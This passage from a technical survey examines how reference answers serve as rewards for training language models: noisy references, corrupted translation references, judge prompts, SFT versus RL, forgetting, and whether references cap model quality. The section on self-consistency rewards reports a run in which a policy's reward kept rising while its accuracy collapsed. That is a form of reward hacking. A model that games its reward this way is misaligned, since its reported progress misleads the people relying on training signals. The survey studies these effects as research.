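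Errors that follow a pattern are probably worse than scattered ones. Suppose thousands of medical references recommend an outdated treatment because they all rely on the same old guideline. The policy can learn that recommendation as a general rule and apply it to new patients, even if each prompt appears only once in training. References written by a single model carry the same risk if that model consistently makes the same mistake.

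Lv and colleagues ran one experiment on open-ended questions, using reward models instead of references. A policy trained with a 75%-accurate reward model did almost as well as one trained with an 85%-accurate model, but a policy trained with a 65%-accurate model did much worse. This suggests that training on long answers can tolerate some wrong rewards, although errors in a reward model differ from errors in a reference answer.

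### Translation metrics with corrupted references

Kim and colleagues tested how changing the reference affects a metric's score for the same translation. They corrupted references in seven ways, using up to 705 references in each of German, Chinese and Korean, then scored translations with eight metrics. Three of the metrics don't use a reference, so the corruption couldn't affect their scores. For the other five, the table gives the violation rate, the share of translations that scored higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one.

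| Corruption | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated passages | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong language | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighboring segment instead | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighboring segment added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Reversed negation | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Swapped names | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

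A low violation rate means that corrupting a reference usually lowers a translation's score, even if the translation is good. That doesn't make the metric a safe reward, because GRPO depends on the better of two translations still scoring higher. The closest evidence is a ranking of nine translation systems with clean and corrupted references. For five of the corruptions, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed places. With references in the wrong language, XCOMET and MetricX reversed three or four pairs. These rankings use averages over many segments, so the order of individual answers to one prompt was probably less stable.

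The result for swapped names is doubtful. A wrong name should make the reference share slightly fewer characters with a correct translation, but the average chrF score rose by 43 points on a 100-point scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that the metrics reward the corruption, but they don't explain why the overlap would increase.

One of the examples points to a problem in how these references were built. The source sentence describes how long a device runs on a full charge and contains no name. The swapped version, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", has a different structure from the clean German reference. It looks like another translation of the sentence with the surname "Weber" in place of the first word. If the swapped references were made from translations closer to the ones under test, that alone would raise chrF. The rise was largest when the fewest names had changed, which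 fits this explanation. Until someone repeats the test with references that differ only in the names, the result is weak evidence that metrics overlook wrong names.

The researchers also tested the effect of naturally occurring errors in references. WMT24 has two human translations, A and B, of its English–German texts. They took 288 segments in which B had no marked errors and scored B with A as the reference. B averaged 59.9 on chrF where A was also free of marked errors and 52.2 where A had at least one. But a reference-free metric also scored B lower where A had errors (0.895 against 0.963), so at least part of the drop came from the segments themselves rather than from errors in A.

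### When a judge disagrees with the reference

A capable equivalence judge may detect that a reference is wrong, but Su and colleagues prompt theirs to check only whether the final result matches the reference. A judge that follows this prompt will accept answers that repeat the error and reject correct ones. There is little evidence on what judges do in such cases. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that language models evaluating translations relied too heavily on the references and gave limited attention to the source text.

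Letting the judge overrule the reference can make the rewards worse. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and the judge would answer 90% of questions correctly by itself. Its answer conflicts with a correct reference on 9.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.10) and with a wrong reference on at most 5%, so the reference is right in about two out of three conflicts. If the judge could answer 99% of questions correctly, the reference would be wrong in about five out of six conflicts. A conflict is therefore a good reason to recheck a reference, but only a very reliable judge should overrule it.

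### Cleaning the references

Changing the training algorithm has not compensated for wrong references. With half the references wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO, including one that corrects for the error rate and was given its true value. None improved every benchmark by more than 2%, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with correct references. Gupta and Joshi conclude that only rechecking the references worked.

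Zhu and Kang's procedure for mathematics could serve this purpose. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and Math-Verify compared the suspect answer with the list. GPT-5 then looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed. Zhu and Kang read 100 random verdicts, revised the judge's prompt to address its mistakes, and repeated this with a new sample. The final 100 verdicts contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

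The researchers were removing correct answers from a deliberately wrong dataset, so a false entry on GPT-5 Pro's list could only make them lose an example. If someone used the same list to extend real references, a false entry would cause new wrong rewards, so the list would need checking.

Yang and colleagues' method lets the policy correct references during training. It tracks the policy's most common answer to each problem. After an initial phase, this answer replaces the reference if its share of the samples has been rising and it was also the most common answer earlier in training. With half the references wrong, the method raised average mathematics accuracy from 36.1 to 44.9 when the errors were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. It works because training on the correct references also improves the policy's answers to the other problems. When 90% of references had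 active errors, accuracy rose only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the model's accuracy before training.

Having several models vote on an answer helps less if they share mistakes, as leading judges often do. Voting is also harder with long answers because two explanations almost never match exactly. A program would have to split the answers into claims and count the agreement on each one.

Dropping doubtful prompts takes less work, but it can remove the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues drop questions that a model always gets wrong. This removes questions paired with another question's reference answer, because no sensible answer matches it. But it keeps questions with a false reference that the model sometimes matches, and these usually do more harm.

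Yang and colleagues tested another filter, a standard method from supervised classification that keeps the examples with the lowest training loss. With active errors in half the references, this filter lowered average accuracy from 35.5 to 18.1, below the untrained model's score. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means only that all the answers in a group received the same reward.

A more promising filter would flag prompts where several strong models agree with one another but not with the reference. Some of these will be hard questions that only the expert answered correctly, so an expert should check the flagged prompts before anyone deletes them.

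## Whether this differs from fine-tuning on the references

Anyone who has prompts and references can also fine-tune on the references directly. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. Reinforcement learning on the same data is therefore worth the extra compute only if it teaches the policy something that fine-tuning doesn't.

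### The same direction at different speeds

Let $p = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ be the policy's probability of writing the reference. SFT follows the gradient of $\log p$. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and the policy answers without reasoning first, the average reward is $p$ itself, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p.$$

SFT and RL with an exact-match reward both push the policy toward the reference, but exact matching scales the average update by $p$, the policy's probability of writing that reference. The average update is half as large as SFT's when $p = 0.5$ and a millionth as large when $p = 0.000001$. In the second case, most steps produce no update, because a policy that samples 16 answers per prompt would write the reference in about one group out of 62,500. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the average multipliers to about 1 and 0.000004, which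 hardly helps with the less likely reference.

The difference between SFT and exact matching adds up over training, mostly while the reference is still unlikely. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of the reference, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, and training moves it along the gradient in small steps. To raise $p$ from 0.000001 to 0.5, SFT needs about 15 units of training and exact matching needs about a million. To go from 0.5 to 0.99, SFT needs about 103 units and exact matching about 108. An exact-match reward can therefore strengthen an answer that the policy already gives, but it can't teach one that the policy practically never gives, such as the exact text of a programmer's patch or a paragraph of expert prose.

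### What a graded score adds

A graded reward gives partial credit to answers that resemble the reference. Suppose the policy writes the reference's exact text 0.1% of the time (score 1), a correct paraphrase 40% of the time (score 0.8) and a wrong answer the rest of the time (score 0.2). The table compares an SFT update large enough to raise the reference's probability to 10% with one reinforcement learning step that multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus its score minus the average score.

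| Answer | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Correct paraphrase | 40.0% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Wrong answer | 59.9% | 54.0% | 45.5% |

SFT reduces the probability of the paraphrase and the wrong answer by the same proportion. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that the SFT objective treats every answer except the reference as equally wrong. In a real network, however, training on the reference would probably make the paraphrase more likely too, because the probabilities of both texts depend on the same parameters.

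Partial credit helps only if better answers get higher scores. BLEU scored the sentence with the wrong treaty date above the correct paraphrase, so reinforcement learning on BLEU could make the false sentence more common. SFT would train only on the reference, which has the correct date.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of answers that score below average. This helps only when the reward distinguishes between sampled answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyze a version of a method called SPIN, which treats the reference as the better answer and whatever the policy samples as the worse one. They prove that its average update is identical to SFT's. Pushing down all samples equally has no average effect, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

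$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Another difference is that reinforcement learning trains the policy on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. The usual argument for this is that the policy learns to recover from errors. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, which can't delete a word they have written. It may apply better to models that reason first, since they can correct themselves before giving a final answer.

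When references are short, the largest difference is probably in reasoning. The reference "1648" contains no reasoning, so SFT trains the policy to give the date immediately. Reinforcement learning lets the policy write its own reasoning and reinforces the reasoning that led to a good score. In Su and colleagues' school mathematics experiment, SFT on the references raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while training with a judge raised it by 19.3.

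This advantage can disappear on long answers, where Kwiatkowski and colleagues' policies almost stopped reasoning. If the reward is the log-probability of the reference after reasoning $z$, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

The term with $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ trains the reasoning, and the other term is SFT on the reference. Once the reasoning is almost gone, essentially only SFT remains. This would explain why those policies predicted the references about as well as SFT models did.

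### Covering every reference or settling on one answer

Norouzi and colleagues' method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), combines partial credit with SFT. It converts the scores into a probability distribution centered on the reference:

$$q(y \mid y^*) \propto e^{\,s(y,\, y^*)/\tau},$$

where $s$ is the similarity and the temperature $\tau$ sets how far the distribution spreads. Training then draws an altered version of the reference from $q$ and treats it as the text to learn. The policy doesn't have to generate anything. At a temperature of zero, the method always draws the reference itself and is the same as SFT.

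The KL divergence $D(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_y a(y) \log \frac{a(y)}{b(y)}$ measures how far distribution $a$ is from $b$, and is very large if $b$ assigns almost no probability to an answer that is likely under $a$. RAML minimizes $D(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus of weight $\tau$ for varied answers minimizes $D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q)$, so it has the same target distribution $q$ but measures the distance in the opposite direction.

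Norouzi and colleagues altered the references with random edits. In speech recognition, the best temperature was 0.9, which changed almost every reference of 20 speech sounds, often by five to nine edits. The error rate still fell from 22.2% to 19.9%. In English–French translation, replacing random words raised the average BLEU score from 36.5 to 36.9. Partial credit can therefore help without reinforcement learning, though the gain in translation was small and random edits would make a page of expert prose incoherent.

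With one reference per prompt, RAML and reinforcement learning have the same ideal policy, $q$. They differ when several references are possible and the prompt doesn't reveal which to expect. The table applies both to the example of the abandoned railway line, in which 40% of planners suggest trains, 30% suggest a cycle path and 30% suggest a footpath.

| Ideal policy | Trains | Cycle path | Footpath | "Good use" |
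|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| RAML, $\tau = 0.1$ | 39% | 29% | 29% | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning, variety bonus of 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 27% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, no bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

SFT and RAML cover all the planners' suggestions because leaving one out would make the divergence very large. Reinforcement learning can leave some out and converge on the consensus answer. Covering the references is usually better for creative writing, but on a factual question it also reproduces the experts' mistakes. If a tenth of historians gave the wrong year for a treaty, an SFT policy would learn to give that year a tenth of the time, while a policy trained with a good equivalence judge would learn to always give the more common year.

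### When the two should coincide

Swamy and colleagues ask why reinforcement learning should beat direct training on the same data. They mainly study human preferences between pairs of answers. A developer can train the policy directly on the pairs, or first train a reward model on them and then use it to score the policy's samples. The reward model can't contain more information about the preferences than the pairs did, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the optimization is exact and the reward models can express the same scoring functions as the policies.

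In practice, the results differed in an experiment where models were trained to summarize text with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. One version used the original pairs. For the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst to form a new pair. The starting model, number of updates and other settings were the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on new samples had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

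Further tests weakened several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the sampling version, so having more training text wasn't the reason. The advantage also persisted when all the original pairs came from a single model.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

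The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish when writing is little harder than judging. For two-word summaries, where this is the case, new samples improved the win rate by about one point at most. When ROUGE-L against a human reference replaced people's preferences, new samples did not help, although a second pass over the original pairs raised the score slightly. To predict a summary's ROUGE-L score, a model has to predict which words the reference contains, and a model that can do that could write the reference.

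In reference-matching training, a program computes the score from the reference instead of predicting it, so the ROUGE-L result doesn't apply directly. But the reference is still the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt, and SFT teaches it without any search. An equivalence judge accepts many answers, and checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing one. If Swamy and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning should therefore improve on SFT most with a judge and least with lexical overlap. In Su and colleagues' experiments, training with a judge beat SFT and training on shared words did not, which fits this prediction, though their judge also graded the tests.

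### Applying what was learned to new rules

The best-known evidence for reinforcement learning over SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that makes 24 from four card values. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The table gives success rates under the new rules for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation.

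| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning started from a model that already had some SFT, because the model needed it to produce answers in a stable format. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

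The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering with "north" and "east" after the prompt had asked for "left" and "right", not because it could no longer navigate. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to training on a fixed prompt, which teaches the model to ignore changes in the instructions. With varied prompts and written reasoning in the training answers, SFT matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

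Two papers also point to differences in the training data and conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning and that a later comparison in mathematics used relatively short training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that also process images, proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

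In the most detailed rebuttal, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. GRPO raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem improved mathematics about as much but did worse on the other tasks. GRPO had eight answers to each prompt and SFT only one, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT data.

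| SFT data | Examples | Other tasks, compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | about 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct answers as GRPO sampled | about 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers as GRPO sampled, right or wrong | about 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, from a mixture of two models | about 138,000 | Better |

Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these answers still contained correct intermediate steps. They also found a wider range of solution methods in the enlarged datasets, including rare ones that the trained models later used on other tasks.

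These results weaken the claim that SFT can only memorize, but they don't show that it can replace reinforcement learning. In the best mixture, 90% of the answers came from a model already trained with GRPO. The averages may also partly measure formatting. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give, so its answers probably weren't in the expected format.

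### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training on new tasks can damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this damage under GRPO and SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. GRPO used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, the older abilities stayed almost unchanged as the model improved on the new tasks. SFT could reach similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

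To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that was shown a picture of a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network answers "4" 60% of the time, "0" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Removing the odd answers while keeping the others in proportion gives 75% "4" and 25% "0", a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting network. SFT with "0" as the label every time gives a divergence of 1.61, although both policies are always right. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one.

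This distance, measured on the new task as the divergence $D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

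Another experiment tested whether the benefit came from penalizing wrong answers. On the science questions, training only on the policy's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. Adding another model's wrong answers to the SFT data as negative examples gave results similar to ordinary SFT. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the penalties. In the mathematics and science experiments, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, much larger models whose writing may differ greatly from what a 3-billion-parameter model would produce. References by human experts could differ just as much.

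With a reference-matching reward, reinforcement learning may lose some of its advantage over SFT in avoiding forgetting. A yes-or-no reward that accepts many answers lets the policy stay near its starting point, but BLEU is highest for the reference's exact text, so the best policy under BLEU can be as far from that starting point as the one SFT aims for. Reinforcement learning may still forget less because it moves toward the reference text more slowly.

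The evidence on free-form answers is mixed. Jiang and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. SFT on 10,000 open-ended prompts lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 0.7 points and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.0, about the same changes as with their reinforcement learning methods. SFT on 100,000 examples lowered the scores by 6.4 and 3.3 points, respectively. They didn't run reinforcement learning on that many prompts, so the larger losses can't be attributed to SFT alone.

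### Comparisons on free-form answers

On instruction following, one pass of SFT took far fewer updates than GRPO, so Chang and colleagues also ran SFT for 1,250 steps, the same number as GRPO. The table compares the benchmark averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

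With equal numbers of updates, BLEU lost its lead on the larger Qwen model and trailed SFT by 1.2 points. On the smaller one it trailed by 3.9 points, and SFT also beat the 36.2 that GRPO had reached with a reward model. These results give no reason to prefer BLEU over SFT for instruction following, at least on benchmark scores. However, Chang and colleagues report that SFT's answers on the larger model averaged 947 tokens, compared with 686 for BLEU, and were somewhat more repetitive.

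Jiang and colleagues' experiments show how much the result depends on the reward. All but the last row used the same 10,000 prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| GRPO, keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |

The BLEU reward scored three to five points below SFT, and the probability reward scored less than a point above it. Only the keyword and style reward was clearly better than SFT. Part of that advantage may come from GPT-4o-mini's choice of keywords and style checks, because SFT was trained without this information about which parts of a reference matter.

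Reinforcement learning also beat SFT on software patches (Wei and colleagues) and Tibetan headlines (Zhang and colleagues), which suggests that it does better when many different answers are good. This pattern is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways.

A fair comparison needs the same starting model, prompts and references for both methods, with each method's settings tuned separately, but it can't match everything else. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, SFT went through each reference about eight times in 1,250 steps, while GRPO went through the prompts once but generated and trained on 40,000 different answers. They conclude that no setup is strictly fair. A practical solution is to try several training lengths and report each method's best result for each amount of compute. Rewording each reference several times would also give SFT more of the variety that GRPO gets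 from sampling.

If the reinforcement learning policy reasons before it answers, the SFT data should include reasoning too, and the study should report who wrote that reasoning. The final test should differ from the training reward and accept good answers that don't resemble the references. A separate check of formatting would have helped in several of these studies.

The most informative comparison to add would be a policy fine-tuned on its own highest-scoring answers, chosen with the same reward GRPO uses. If it matched GRPO and both beat SFT on the references, the gain would come from training the policy on its own high-scoring answers, and penalizing bad answers would be unnecessary. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version of this test on science questions, but neither Chang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues ran it on free-form answers.

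## Whether the reference author's ability limits the model

A reference gets the highest score that a similarity reward can give. An answer that improves on it, by correcting a mistake or explaining something better, differs from it and so scores lower. Training then pulls the policy back toward the reference, so the policy could learn to write as well as the reference's author but no better. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) argues similarly that SFT can't take a model beyond the people or models whose texts it imitates.

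A reference might read "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it." A policy that copies this sentence and adds "because its molecules lock into an open lattice" gives a better explanation, but its BLEU score falls from 1 to 0.63. Replacing "expands" with "shrinks" in the copied sentence makes it false but lowers the score only to 0.87.

### Where the ceiling applies

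The reference's quality limits a policy only when the policy's answers come near that quality. Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 10, the reference is rated 7, and the reward depends only on how close an answer's rating is to 7. Among answers rated 3, 6 and 9, the 6 gets the highest reward. Training will therefore improve a policy that mostly writes 3s and worsen one that mostly writes 9s. Real answers vary in more than one way, so a policy trained to match a doctor's references might learn medicine but lose some of its clarity.

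The reference author's ability limits the model less when the reward covers only part of the text. Under Jiang and colleagues' keyword reward, the extra clause about the lattice would not lower the score if it contained no keywords, though a style check on length might penalize it.

Using a collection of human answers instead of one reference per prompt doesn't remove this limit. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes training a second network, a discriminator, to tell human answers from the policy's. The policy earns a higher reward for answers that the discriminator classifies as human. The discriminator keeps retraining as the policy changes, so the policy can't fool it the same way for long. But an answer better than any person would write also differs from human answers, and if the discriminator can detect the difference, the answer earns a low reward.

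### When only the conclusion counts

When an equivalence judge compares short conclusions, the reference author's ability limits the model much less. If the reference is "1648", every answer that concludes with 1648 earns the full reward. The policy therefore no longer loses reward for reasoning better than the author, though it still can't score higher than the reference.

Scattered mistakes by the author don't limit the model to the author's accuracy either. Suppose an author gives the right conclusion to 80% of questions and makes unpredictable mistakes on the rest. On a new question, the right conclusion earns an average reward of 0.8, while a wrong one earns at most 0.2. The best policy therefore always gives the right conclusion, which makes it more accurate than the author. The policy picks up the author's mistakes only when they follow a pattern, such as always leaving out negative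 solutions.

### When many authors' errors cancel out

Mistakes can also cancel out across authors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this in models trained only to imitate. If a model perfectly learns the mixture of $k$ experts' answers, sampling from it is like asking an expert picked at random. Write $R(f_i)$ for the average quality of expert $i$'s answers and $\bar f$ for the mixture. Then

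$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

so the model can't beat the best expert. It may do so if it always gives its most likely answer instead of sampling. For example, if every expert finds the best chess move 40% of the time and otherwise picks among many worse ones, the best move is still the most common, and the model plays it every time.

The researchers tested this with 50-million-parameter chess models trained on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without the rules or a view of the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. When the models nearly always chose their most likely move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third didn't surpass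 the players in its training games.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's result to a lack of variety in its training games. Moves in common positions varied less than in the other two sets, so there were probably fewer independent mistakes to cancel out. Choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The models seem to have gained mainly by avoiding blunders at a few critical moments. The researchers stress that this isn't evidence that a model found solutions no human expert could.

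Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But real people often share misconceptions, so the most common answer can be wrong. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still surpass every expert if the experts write mostly about what they know. This is a reason to have lawyers write the reference answers to legal questions and doctors those to medical questions, rather than assign the questions at random. A model may also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

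These experiments used imitation, but reinforcement learning should have a similar effect without any change to how the model samples, because it already favors the most common or consensus answer. This can remove individual authors' mistakes from the policy's answers, but it also tends to remove insights that only the best author had.

### Human references in translation

The ceiling matters more as models become able to write better answers than the references. In the WMT translation competitions, human references usually ranked first until 2024, when none did, according to the full rankings compiled by Kim and colleagues. Two of the English–German competitions had two references each.

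| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

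Only English–German appears in all three years, and the annotators, guidelines and texts changed, so the table can't show exactly how fast references lost their lead. The Chinese–English result also shows that a poor reference could fall far behind before 2024. Still, training a policy as good as the leading systems of 2024 on similarity to these references would probably have made its translations worse on average, though a smaller policy could have learned from them.

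A model that translates better than people on average can still do worse on some sentences. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 inputs across 109 languages that leading systems struggle to translate, each with a correct human translation. For example, when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for the nurses, although the record shows that they are men. The collection shows that a reference can correct a policy that translates better on average than the reference's author, but not how common such failures are, because contributors chose examples that models fail on.

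### Weaker and stronger authors

Chang and colleagues found that, with BLEU as the reward, references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked almost as well as Claude's. If the reference author's ability were the main limit on training, the more capable author should have produced a clearly better policy.

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied who wrote the references given to a judge. Eleven language models served as judges and chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with people's on five datasets. The references came either from the judge itself or from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

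| What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No reference, basic prompt | 72.3% |
| No reference, detailed prompt | 73.7% |
| Its own reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, same prompt as with its own | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, told to choose the more similar answer | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's reference, detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added only 0.7 points, less than the uncertainty in the averages. Detailed instructions on how to use the reference added another five points. But those instructions also require the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. A judge that follows them would penalize the added clause about the ice lattice, so the prompt that worked best also limits how far the model can improve on the reference.

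The same kind of judging also improved training. Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, write references for two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each policy on the references with SFT. Each policy then judged pairs of its own answers using the reference, and DPO made the preferred answers more likely. This second stage added roughly 20 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard (the paper's abstract and introduction give slightly different figures). It also beat the same procedure without references by 5.3 and 3.6 points. A strong author's references therefore contained useful information that SFT alone had not taught the policies. Both policies probably remained weaker than DeepSeek-V3, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can surpass the reference author.

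*Compute as Teacher* offers better evidence for that, because the starting model writes the references. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and a frozen copy of the starting model merges them into a reference. On mathematics problems, the policy's final results are compared with the merged answer. On medical conversations, the frozen copy turns the merged answer into a list of yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o checks which of them each sampled answer meets.

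Merging can produce a reference better than the answers that went into it. On MATH-500, a single answer from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 79% of the time, the most common of eight answers 81%, and the merged answer 85%. When the model had only one answer to rewrite, accuracy was 80%, so most of the gain came from combining several answers. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight answers were wrong.

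*Compute as Teacher* shows that a model can learn from references no better than its own combined answers. The researchers tested three models on both tasks, and in five of the six cases the trained policy surpassed its first merged references. The medical results call for some caution because GPT-4o also graded that test, though with criteria that physicians had written. As the policy improves, its answers lead to better references, which raises the limit on its performance. The gains stopped once the policy's answers had become so similar that merging them added little.

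Other ways of using the policy's own answers have had much worse results. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the most common answer in a group serves as the reference. At the start of one run, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. If all ten answers to a problem are wrong and only two agree, for example, those two are rewarded by mistake but the other eight are correctly rejected. This protection disappears as the policy's answers converge. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, and in another, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward kept rising. An outside author can prevent this even without being more capable than the policy, because the reference doesn't change with the policy's mistakes.

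### Rewards for beating the reference

Another way to remove the ceiling is to reward answers for being better than the reference instead of similar to it. In Lei and colleagues' method, a judge compares the policy's answer with the reference and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long writing tasks, varying only who wrote the references. The table gives the model's scores on WritingBench.

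| Author of the references | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.71 |
| The starting model | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

The policy improved about as much when trained to beat its own earlier answers as when trained to beat another model's. Training it to beat the best references made it worse than it was before training. Lei and colleagues explain that the policy rarely beat these references, so it received too few positive rewards to learn steadily. It is hard to say which reference author was stronger, since Qwen-Plus scored only 77.62 on this benchmark, less than the policy scored before training.

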